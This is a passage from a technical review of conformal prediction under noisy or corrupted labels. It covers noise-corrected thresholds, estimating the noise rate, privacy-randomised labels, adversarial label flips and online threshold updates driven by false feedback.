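where both shares count the records whose score for "cat" is at or below the threshold. With ten classes and an ε of 0.1, the multiplier is 0.1. If the shares are 90% and 5%, the inflation is 8.5 percentage points, so the sets contain "cat" for 98.5% of real cats.

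The threshold for a class is the smallest of its scores whose position in the sorted list, as a share of the class, is at least

1 − alpha − inflation + safety term.

The safety term covers the sampling error in the estimated inflation. It shrinks slowly, as one over the square root of the size of the smallest class. In the cat example, with 1,000 calibration images and 100 per class, it is about 10 points. This is more than the 8.5 points of inflation, so the threshold ends up slightly above the standard one. With 10,000 images, the safety term is about 3.4 points, and the threshold falls to roughly the 85% quantile.

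The corrected threshold gives every class at least 90% coverage, however inaccurate the classifier is, provided that the noise matrix is correct. Sesia and colleagues also offer an optimistic version, which uses the standard threshold whenever it is lower than the corrected one. Their proof for this version requires the inflation to exceed a positive margin at every possible threshold, which no ordinary calibration set can satisfy because inflation is zero at a threshold high enough to admit every label. Presumably the proof needs the margin only near the thresholds that the method might choose.

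The optimistic version did well in their experiments. They simulated data with four classes and 50 input variables, trained a random forest on 10,000 noisy examples, and varied ε from 0 to 0.2. As the calibration set grew, the standard prediction sets stayed about the same size, but the corrected sets shrank.

They also tested it on CIFAR-10H, drawing one annotator's label for each photograph. About 4.6% of these labels were wrong. They treated the errors as uniform noise with an ε of 0.051, although people do not confuse classes at random. With a single threshold for all classes, coverage stayed valid, and the prediction sets became smaller as the calibration set grew from 500 to 9,500 images. Class-specific thresholds needed more data to show a clear gain, because each uses only a tenth of the images.

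### Where the safety margin goes

Clarkson and colleagues use a single threshold for all classes and call their method contamination-robust conformal prediction. With uniform noise and equally common classes, their safety term is approximately

2ε(1 − 1/K)/(1 − ε) × √(πK/n).

They tested it on their two simulated five-class problems, with 10,000 calibration points and an ε of 0.2, for which the safety term is 1.6 points. For every dataset and model, the corrected sets covered 91.5% to 91.7% of true labels, about the 90% target plus the safety term. The sets averaged 1.5 to 3.1 labels, compared with 2.7 to 3.5 without the correction.

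They also used CIFAR-10N, in which three online workers labelled each photograph. They calculated the noise matrix by comparing the workers' labels with the true labels, which few users would have.

| Labels used for training and calibration | Wrong labels | Standard method | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three workers | 9.0% | 94.0% coverage, 2.00 labels | 89.9% coverage, 1.55 labels |
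| First worker's label | 17.2% | 97.3% coverage, 3.00 labels | 90.2% coverage, 1.67 labels |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 99.0% coverage, 5.47 labels | 91.7% coverage, 2.19 labels |

These corrected coverages are lower than the method should give. For uniform noise at the same error rates, the safety term would add about 2 points for the first worker's labels and 8 points for the worst labels, so coverage should have been about 92% and 98%. Either the experiment left the term out, or the workers' errors violated the assumption behind the matrix. Workers make more mistakes on photographs that are also hard for the model, so the wrong labels fall into the prediction sets more often than the correction allows. The correction then lowers the threshold too far, and the extra coverage from the safety term makes the resulting loss harder to see.

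### Many classes

The safety terms in Sesia et al. and Clarkson et al. depend on how many calibration examples each class has, because both methods estimate separate score distributions for each class. With 1,000 classes and 25,000 images, a class has only 25 images on average.

For uniform noise, Penso and colleagues avoid this by estimating only two overall averages, the noisy coverage and the mean set size. With probability at least 1 − δ, their estimate of clean coverage is wrong at every threshold by no more than

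√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) × (1 + ε)/(1 − ε).

The number of classes does not appear in this formula. The user chooses a threshold whose estimated clean coverage is 90% plus this term. The 90% guarantee then holds for nearly every calibration set, whereas the other two methods guarantee 90% on average over calibration sets.

Penso and colleagues compared the three safety terms at ε = 0.2, with δ = 0.001 for their own method. The table gives the terms in percentage points.

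| Dataset | Classes | Calibration images | Noise-aware | Contamination-robust | Adaptive (Sesia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10,000 | 3.0 | 8.8 | 16.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 5,000 | 4.3 | 17.6 | 38.2 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 25,000 | 1.9 | 17.7 | 46.6 |

With a 90% target, a term of 10 points or more raises the required coverage to at least 100%, so the prediction sets contain every class. The average set size was measured over 1,000 random splits of each dataset, using adaptive prediction sets (APS).

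| Dataset | Clean labels | Noisy labels, uncorrected | Corrected without a safety term | Noise-aware | Contamination-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.5 | 50.5 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 25.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 14.9 | 99.7 | 14.0 | 22.6 | 200 |
| ImageNet | 16.6 | 502.6 | 16.7 | 20.9 | 1,000 |

Without a correction, the prediction sets contain about half of all classes, because they have to include half of the random labels to reach 90% coverage. On ImageNet, the correction removes almost 500 labels from the average set.

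Without any safety term, the correction gave clean coverage between 89.3% and 90.1% on all four datasets and with three different scores. Penso and colleagues conclude that the existing safety terms are far too conservative. That is true for average coverage, but their own safety term protects against an unlucky calibration set with 99.9% confidence, and it would be a third smaller at 90% confidence.

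The term also rules out small calibration sets. With a 90% target, an ε of 0.2 and 99.9% confidence, it exceeds 10 points when there are fewer than about 930 calibration images. It is independent of the number of classes only for uniform noise. For a general noise matrix, Penso and colleagues consider all available safety terms ineffective.

### Finding the noise rate

Users seldom know ε in advance. Sesia and colleagues estimate it from a classifier's accuracy on a small set of clean labels and on a larger set of noisy ones:

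ε = (clean accuracy − noisy accuracy)/(clean accuracy − 1/K).

For example, if a ten-class model agrees with 95% of clean labels and 86.5% of noisy ones, the implied ε is 0.085/0.85, or 0.1. Comparing the model's confusion matrices on clean and noisy labels can also give the full noise matrix, but this requires enough clean examples of every class.

A wrong estimate changes coverage in a predictable way. If the user assumes a rate ε′ when the true rate is ε, then for a 90% target

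clean coverage = 90% − (ε′ − ε) × (0.9 − S/K)/(1 − ε).

With ten classes and one label per set, coverage falls by about 0.9 points for each percentage point by which the user overestimates ε. Assuming 0.15 when the truth is 0.1 reduces coverage to 85.6%, while assuming 0.05 raises it to 94.4%. The low end of the plausible range is therefore the cautious choice.

Clarkson and colleagues suggest that a user who knows only an upper limit on ε can use it as a worst case. This works for the safety term, which grows with ε. But the correction also grows with ε, usually faster, so using the upper limit throughout can leave coverage below the target.

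Sesia and colleagues account for uncertainty about ε with a confidence interval. In simulations with two classes, the interval version gave clearly smaller sets than the standard method only when the clean sample was large. Using the best estimate of ε instead worked about as well as knowing its true value, but this approach has no formal guarantee.

A user with clean labels could also calibrate on those alone. With 200 clean labels, the standard deviation of coverage is then about 2.1 percentage points. Using the same labels to estimate ε for the ten-class model above, and then correcting a very large noisy calibration set, reduces it to about 1.5 points. The gain from correction is small and depends on the noise being uniform. The case for correction is stronger when the user wants a separate threshold for each class and has only a few clean examples of each.

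### Regression

*Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* extends the matrix method to numerical outcomes. It assumes that each recorded value is the true value plus random noise with a known distribution, and that for a given true value, the noise does not depend on the input. The method divides the outcomes into narrow bins, so the table N has one row and one column per bin. Noise blurs each row of the clean table, and the method recovers the clean table by deconvolution, which reverses the blurring. The method then starts from the standard threshold and lowers it in small steps for as long as the estimated clean coverage stays at 90% or more.

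The experiments predicted age from chest X-rays and from X-rays of children's hands. The noise was Gaussian, with a standard deviation one fifth that of the ages, and affected only the calibration labels. The score was the absolute error divided by the model's estimate of its uncertainty.

| Calibration | Chest: threshold | Chest: coverage | Hand: threshold | Hand: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
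| Clean labels | 2.48 | 90.0% | 2.40 | 90.1% |
| Noisy labels, uncorrected | 3.73 | 96.1% | 3.31 | 94.1% |
| Corrected, assuming noise of 0.15 | 2.71 | 91.5% | 2.44 | 90.8% |
| Corrected, assuming noise of 0.20 (the truth) | 2.53 | 90.6% | 2.42 | 90.1% |
| Corrected, assuming noise of 0.25 | 2.36 | 88.5% | 2.37 | 89.7% |

Overestimating the noise by a quarter reduced coverage by at most about 2 points. The paper also reports interval lengths, but they are harder to interpret. For a given model, the average length should be proportional to the threshold, yet on the chest X-rays the corrected intervals were 16% longer than the clean ones, although the threshold was only 2% higher.

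The method estimates the noise level without clean labels by averaging the lowest 1% of the model's predicted variances. A model trained on noisy labels learns to predict the natural spread of outcomes plus the noise, so if the natural spread is close to zero for some inputs, the smallest predicted variances consist almost entirely of noise. This gave estimates of 0.205 for a true level of 0.2 and 0.314 for a true level of 0.3, and coverage stayed at or above 90%. If no inputs had a natural spread close to zero, the estimate would be too high and the intervals too short. The method has no safety term, so the coverage seen in these experiments isn't guaranteed.

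### Labels randomised for privacy

The uniform-noise formula is exact when someone adds the noise on purpose. In local differential privacy, people randomise their own data before sending it to an organisation they do not trust. Penso, Goldberger and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy*, apply this to calibration labels. Each person reports the true label with a fixed probability and otherwise picks one of the others at random. The privacy loss, λ, limits how much the report reveals: no report is more than e^λ times as likely under one true label as under another. The noise rate is then

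ε = K/(K − 1 + e^λ).

The organisation knows ε exactly and can solve for the threshold without seeing any true label. The errors cannot depend on the input or the model, as long as people follow the protocol.

For a fixed level of privacy, the label noise and the number of people needed both rise steeply with the number of classes. At a λ of 3, ε is 0.34 with ten classes and 0.84 with 100. To keep the safety term for uniform noise at 5 points with 99.9% confidence, the organisation would need about 7,000 people with ten classes and about 220,000 with 100.

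A second scheme avoids this growth because its noise does not depend on the number of classes. Each person computes their own score and gives a randomised answer to one yes-or-no question, whether the score is below a proposed threshold. The organisation corrects for the randomisation, adjusts the threshold, and asks a new group. The scheme also keeps the inputs private, but people need access to the model, and each question uses up some of the participants.

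### Cleaning the labels first

A user can also try to find the wrong labels and remove them before calibrating. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* describes a way to do this without clean labels. The method draws a very large number of random subsets of the data, trains and cross-validates a classifier on each, and scores each record by the average error of the subsets that contain it. A wrong label slightly raises the noise level of every subset that contains it. With 1,000 records, 200 of them wrong, and subsets that include each record with a probability of 0.4, the average scores of wrong and correct records differ by only about 0.0015. In a simulation with 2 million subsets, the scores clearly separated the two groups.

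The theory assumes that correctly and incorrectly labeled records have the same distribution of inputs, that most labels are correct, and that a classifier's error rises with the share of wrong labels. The first assumption fails if, for example, annotators mislabel blurred photographs more often than sharp ones.

Cleaning before calibration carries the same risk as trimming by score, because a correct label on a hard example can look like a mistake. If the procedure removed all 200 wrong records but also the 5% of correct records with the highest scores, clean coverage would fall to 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Having a person recheck the flagged records avoids this loss, as it does with trimming.

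### When someone chose the errors

These corrections all assume that the wrong labels are random, at least within each class. In the earlier example of 99 calibration photographs with ten classes and a 90% target, if an audit finds that about one label in ten is wrong, a user who assumes uniform noise lowers the threshold from the 90th smallest score to about the 82nd.

If an attacker takes the ten photographs with the highest scores, on which the model was confidently wrong, and replaces their labels with the model's answers, those ten scores become the lowest in the list. The 82nd smallest recorded score is then the 72nd smallest clean score, and clean coverage is 72%.

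| What happened to the labels | Clean coverage at rank 90 | Clean coverage at rank 82 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 90% | 82% |
| Uniform noise with ε = 0.1 | 98% | 90% |
| Ten labels flipped by the attacker | 80% | 72% |

The last two rows have about the same number of wrong labels but differ in where those labels fall. The correction assumes that a random label falls in a prediction set about 10% of the time, so it counts nearly all of the 82 covered labels as correct. The attacker's labels always fall in the sets, so only 72 of the 82 are correct.

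The rank shift for ten altered points would protect coverage here, but with 99 calibration points it makes the threshold infinite.

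## Calibrating from a stream of corrupted feedback

The methods described so far compute one threshold from a fixed set of labelled examples. Other methods adjust the threshold after every prediction. They need neither a calibration set nor exchangeable data, but false reports about whether past prediction sets contained the true label can make the threshold too high or too low.

### Adjusting the threshold after every prediction

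Online conformal prediction starts from any reasonable threshold and applies the same update in every round:

new threshold = old threshold + η(e − alpha).

Here e is 1 if the prediction set missed the true label and 0 if it contained it, and η is a user-chosen step size. With alpha = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005. The threshold stays level over time only if hits outnumber misses nine to one, a miss rate of 10%.

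The proof makes no assumption about the data except that scores lie between 0 and some maximum B. When the threshold is above B, the set contains every label, so the round is a hit and the threshold falls. When it is below 0, the set is empty, so the round is a miss and the threshold rises. The threshold therefore never strays outside the range by more than one step. After T rounds, its total change is η times (number of misses − alpha × T), and this change cannot exceed B + η. The miss rate therefore differs from alpha by at most

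(B + η)/(ηT).

With B = 1, η = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, that is 0.21 percentage points, even if an adversary chooses the data.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method in a slightly different form, which adjusts the level of the quantile instead of the threshold. They tested it on the daily volatility of stock prices. With a fixed level, coverage fell far below 90% for long periods, as it did for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage over two-year windows varied no more than chance would explain. The formal guarantee is much weaker. With their step size of 0.005, it ensures a miss rate within one point of the target only after about 18,000 trading days, or 70 years.

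The guarantee also covers only the total number of misses. A method that outputs every label in nine rounds out of ten and an empty set in the tenth satisfies it. Even on independent data from one distribution, a fixed step size keeps the threshold moving, so the chance of a miss varies from round to round. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that some of this instability is unavoidable for any method that forces the miss rate towards alpha faster than 1/√T on every possible data stream. Such a method has less stable coverage on independent data than split conformal prediction.

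### What false reports do

With false reports, the update brings the reported miss rate to alpha, and the true miss rate can settle somewhere else. Suppose each report is wrong with probability f, independently of everything else. If the true miss rate is m, the reported rate is m(1 − f) + (1 − m)f. Setting this equal to alpha gives

m = (alpha − f)/(1 − 2f).

With alpha = 0.1 and f = 0.05, the true miss rate is 5.6%. Hits are much more common than misses, so most false reports record hits as misses and push the threshold up.

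Once f exceeds alpha, even sets that contain every label produce too many reported misses, and the threshold climbs without limit. A fixed calibration set breaks down at the same share of bad data. If f is 0.15 for 10,000 rounds and η is 0.05, the threshold reaches about 25 on a scale where the highest score is 1. Once the reports are correct again, the threshold falls by only 0.005 per round, so every set contains every label for about 4,800 more rounds.

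Reports that hide misses push the true miss rate above the target. Suppose a hospital learns of a missed diagnosis only when the patient comes back, half of these patients go elsewhere, and the system counts every patient who doesn't return as a success. The reported miss rate is then half the true rate, so if the system holds the reported rate at its 10% target, the true rate settles at 20%.

| Reports (alpha = 0.1) | True long-run miss rate |
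|---|---|
| All correct | 10% |
| 2% wrong at random | 8.3% |
| 5% wrong at random | 5.6% |
| 10% or more wrong at random | 0% |
| A quarter of misses hidden | 13.3% |
| Half of misses hidden | 20% |

Skipping the rounds without feedback hardly helps. If the hospital hears about every correct diagnosis but only half of the missed ones, the miss rate settles at about 18%. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) corrects for missing feedback by dividing each step by the probability of seeing the label. This preserves the long-run guarantee only if the user knows that probability and it depends only on the input. The hospital fails the second condition, because the probability there depends on whether the prediction set missed the diagnosis.

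Wang and colleagues allow any sequence of false reports, including one that an adversary chooses. Their bound on the gap between the miss rate and alpha adds two terms to (B + η)/(ηT). The first is the difference between the number of hits reported as misses and the number of misses reported as hits, divided by T. The second accounts for how far the threshold may have drifted outside the range of the scores. For random errors, these terms total about 2f, or 10 percentage points at f = 0.05, whereas the actual gap is 4.4 points.

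The drift term is unnecessary. Only false misses can make the threshold drift upwards, and whatever part of their effect remains in the threshold has not yet reduced the number of true misses. Keeping track of the signs in the proof shows that the gap is at most (B + η)/(ηT) plus the larger of the two counts, divided by T. Each false report therefore changes the number of misses by at most one, much as each replaced calibration point changes the rank of the threshold by at most one.

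This gives a simple defence against an adversary who can falsify only a limited number of reports. If at most 300 of 10,000 reports can be false, the user runs the update with alpha = 0.07, and the true miss rate is at most 10% plus the usual 0.2 points. If every report is correct, coverage is about 93%. The defence fails once the share of false reports could reach the target miss rate of 10%, because alpha would then have to be zero or negative.

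### Rejecting impossible reports

Some false reports are easy to recognise. If the threshold is at or above B, the set contains every label, so a reported miss must be false. If the threshold is below 0, the set is empty, so a reported hit must be false. Wang and colleagues' first method, filtering, ignores the report in these rounds and applies the update for the outcome that must have occurred. The user needs to know only the range of the scores.

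Filtering keeps the threshold from drifting far outside the range, however many reports are false, so the threshold recovers quickly when the errors stop. Filtering does not correct false reports while the threshold is inside the range. If half the misses are hidden, for example, the threshold can settle well inside the range while the true miss rate is still 20%.

Random errors at a rate f above alpha still force some prediction sets to contain every label. While the threshold is below B, reported misses raise it by at least η(f − alpha) per round on average. Once it is at or above B, it falls by η × alpha per round. These changes balance only if the threshold is at or above B in at least a share 1 − alpha/f of the rounds. With alpha = 0.1 and f = 0.2, at least half of the prediction sets contain every label.

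Wang and colleagues tested this on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, with a 90% coverage target and random errors in the reports. The standard method's coverage rose to nearly 100%, and its prediction sets grew to include almost all 100 classes. Filtering gave clearly smaller sets, but coverage was still above the target and increased with f.

### Measuring the error rate with deliberate probes

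If the user knows f, the bias can be removed. Instead of e, the update uses

(reported e − f)/(1 − 2f),

whose average equals the true outcome. With f = 0.2, a reported miss counts as 1.33 misses and a reported hit as −0.33.

Wang and colleagues' second method, active compensation, estimates f by using some rounds as probes. In a probe, the system outputs either every label or an empty set, so it already knows whether the set contains the true label, and any report to the contrary is false. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the first 50 rounds were probes, 45 with full sets and 5 with empty ones. This split gives a miss rate of exactly 10%, so the probes do not disturb the long-run guarantee. However, a hospital using this split would have to give five patients an empty list of diagnoses. The remaining rounds combine the correction with filtering.

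In principle, the method tolerates any random error rate below 50%, the rate at which the reports carry no information. In the experiment, average coverage stayed close to 90% at every error rate tested, and the sets were much smaller than with filtering alone. Estimating f from the probes worked about as well as knowing it.

These are averages over 10,000 runs, in which overestimates and underestimates of f largely cancel. For a single run in which the threshold stays inside the range, using an estimate f′ gives a miss rate of

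alpha + (f′ − f)(1 − 2 × alpha)/(1 − 2f).

With f = 0.05, an estimate of f from 50 probes has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and an error of that size moves the miss rate by 2.7 points. Reducing that shift to 1 point takes about 375 probes. At 95% confidence, the formal guarantee is looser still, with an allowance of about 27 points for estimating f from 50 probes.

The correction also assumes that hits and misses are equally likely to be misreported. If half the misses are reported as hits and every hit is reported correctly, about 2.5 of the 50 probes produce a false report. The estimated f is about 6%, and the correction raises the true miss rate from 20% to about 29%. A user who suspects this could estimate the two error rates separately, but five empty sets are too few to measure how often misses are reported as hits.

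Errors that persist over time allow a different kind of probe. A stuck sensor may invert every report for hours and then recover. Wang and colleagues divide the stream into frames, probe the first round of each, and use the result to treat all reports in that frame as either true or inverted. The gap in the miss rate is at most the share of rounds in a frame where the report is inverted and the first was true, or the reverse, plus terms that shrink with T. If at most 5 rounds in every 100 differ from the first in this way, the gap is at most about 5 percentage points for large T.

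They tested this on 15,557 photographs for which a model predicted the average aesthetic rating. The reports switched at random between correct and inverted periods, which lasted 200 rounds on average, so half of all reports were false. With frequent probes, coverage was close to 90%. With rare probes, the information went out of date and coverage rose above the target. The intervals were shortest at a moderate probing frequency, because each probe with a full set also adds to the average length.

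A deliberate attacker can defeat the probes because they follow a fixed schedule and a set with all 100 labels is easy to recognise. An attacker who reports truthfully on the probes and lies in the other rounds violates the assumption about frames, and the system would accept the lies.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) does not use reports on past prediction sets. In randomly chosen rounds, its system obtains the true label instead of making a prediction, for example by passing the case to a human expert. It learns only from these labels, so false reports on the other rounds have no effect. Because the rounds are chosen at random, misses cannot be selectively left out of the data. Over 10,000 rounds, the system would need about 460 labels. The method requires a trusted source for these labels, and expected coverage can fall short of the chosen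 level by an amount that shrinks only as 1/T^(1/3), where T is the number of rounds.

### When the labels are wrong

Probes cannot detect wrong labels. If the system computes e by checking whether the set contains a recorded label, a set of all labels always contains it, even if that label is wrong. The estimated error rate is therefore close to zero however noisy the labels are.

For uniform label noise, *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* presents a correction based on the pinball loss. With alpha = 0.1, each unit by which the threshold exceeds the score adds 0.1 to the loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 0.9. The average loss is therefore lowest at the 90% quantile of the scores, and the standard update moves the threshold a small step down the slope of this loss.

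The robust pinball loss estimates what the loss would have been with the true label. For noise rate ε and K classes, it is

(loss for the recorded label − ε × average loss over all K labels)/(1 − ε).

Its slope applies the identity for uniform noise in every round. In place of a hit counted as 1 or 0, the update uses

(recorded hit − ε × set size/K)/(1 − ε).

The correction needs only the recorded outcome, the set size and the noise rate ε. With ten classes, an ε of 0.1 and a set of two labels, it counts a recorded hit as 1.09 and a recorded miss as −0.02. With step size η, a recorded hit then lowers the threshold by 0.19η instead of 0.1η, which offsets the extra misses caused by random labels.

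Each correction is right only on average, so the guarantee holds with high probability, and the gap shrinks as 1/√T instead of 1/T. For ε = 0.1, η = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, the bound at 95% confidence is about 6 percentage points, and reaching 1 point takes about 400,000 rounds. The slower rate appears even when ε is zero, so it comes partly from the method of proof.

The measured gaps were much smaller. The experiments used a ResNet-18 classifier, a 90% target and artificial noise, with results averaged over four scores. The step size was either fixed at 0.05 or shrank over time.

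| Dataset and step size | ε | Standard: distance from 90% coverage | Standard: set size | Robust loss: distance from 90% coverage | Robust loss: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, shrinking | 0.05 | 4.1 points | 6.5 | 0.2 points | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100, shrinking | 0.15 | 8.4 points | 29.4 | 0.2 points | 4.1 |
| ImageNet, shrinking | 0.05 | 4.5 points | 31.2 | 0.1 points | 7.5 |
| ImageNet, shrinking | 0.15 | 8.4 points | 171.2 | 0.2 points | 13.1 |
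| ImageNet, fixed | 0.15 | 8.6 points | 318.0 | 0.2 points | 90.5 |

The figures for the standard method probably understate the eventual damage. On ImageNet with shrinking steps and an ε of 0.15, its prediction sets average 171 of 1,000 classes and cover 98.4% of true labels but only about 86% of recorded labels. The threshold had therefore not yet settled, and a longer stream would have pushed it higher.

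The last row also shows that a fixed step size can make the prediction sets much larger. When the score was one minus the classifier's probability, the corrected ImageNet sets averaged 347 labels with fixed steps and 39 with shrinking steps. With fixed steps, one miss raises the threshold by roughly 0.05, which is probably often enough to push it above the maximum score of 1, at which point the set includes all 1,000 classes.

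The correction requires uniform noise with a known rate. In a further test on CIFAR-10, an existing algorithm estimated this rate, ε, from the noisy training labels, without any clean labels.

| True ε | Estimated ε | Standard: distance from 90% coverage | Robust loss: distance from 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 7.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 8.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 9.0 points | 2.3 points |

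The standard method errs only by making its prediction sets too large. The corrected method can make them too large or too small, as with a fixed calibration set, and estimating a rate of 0.23 when the true rate is 0.2 pushes coverage too low.
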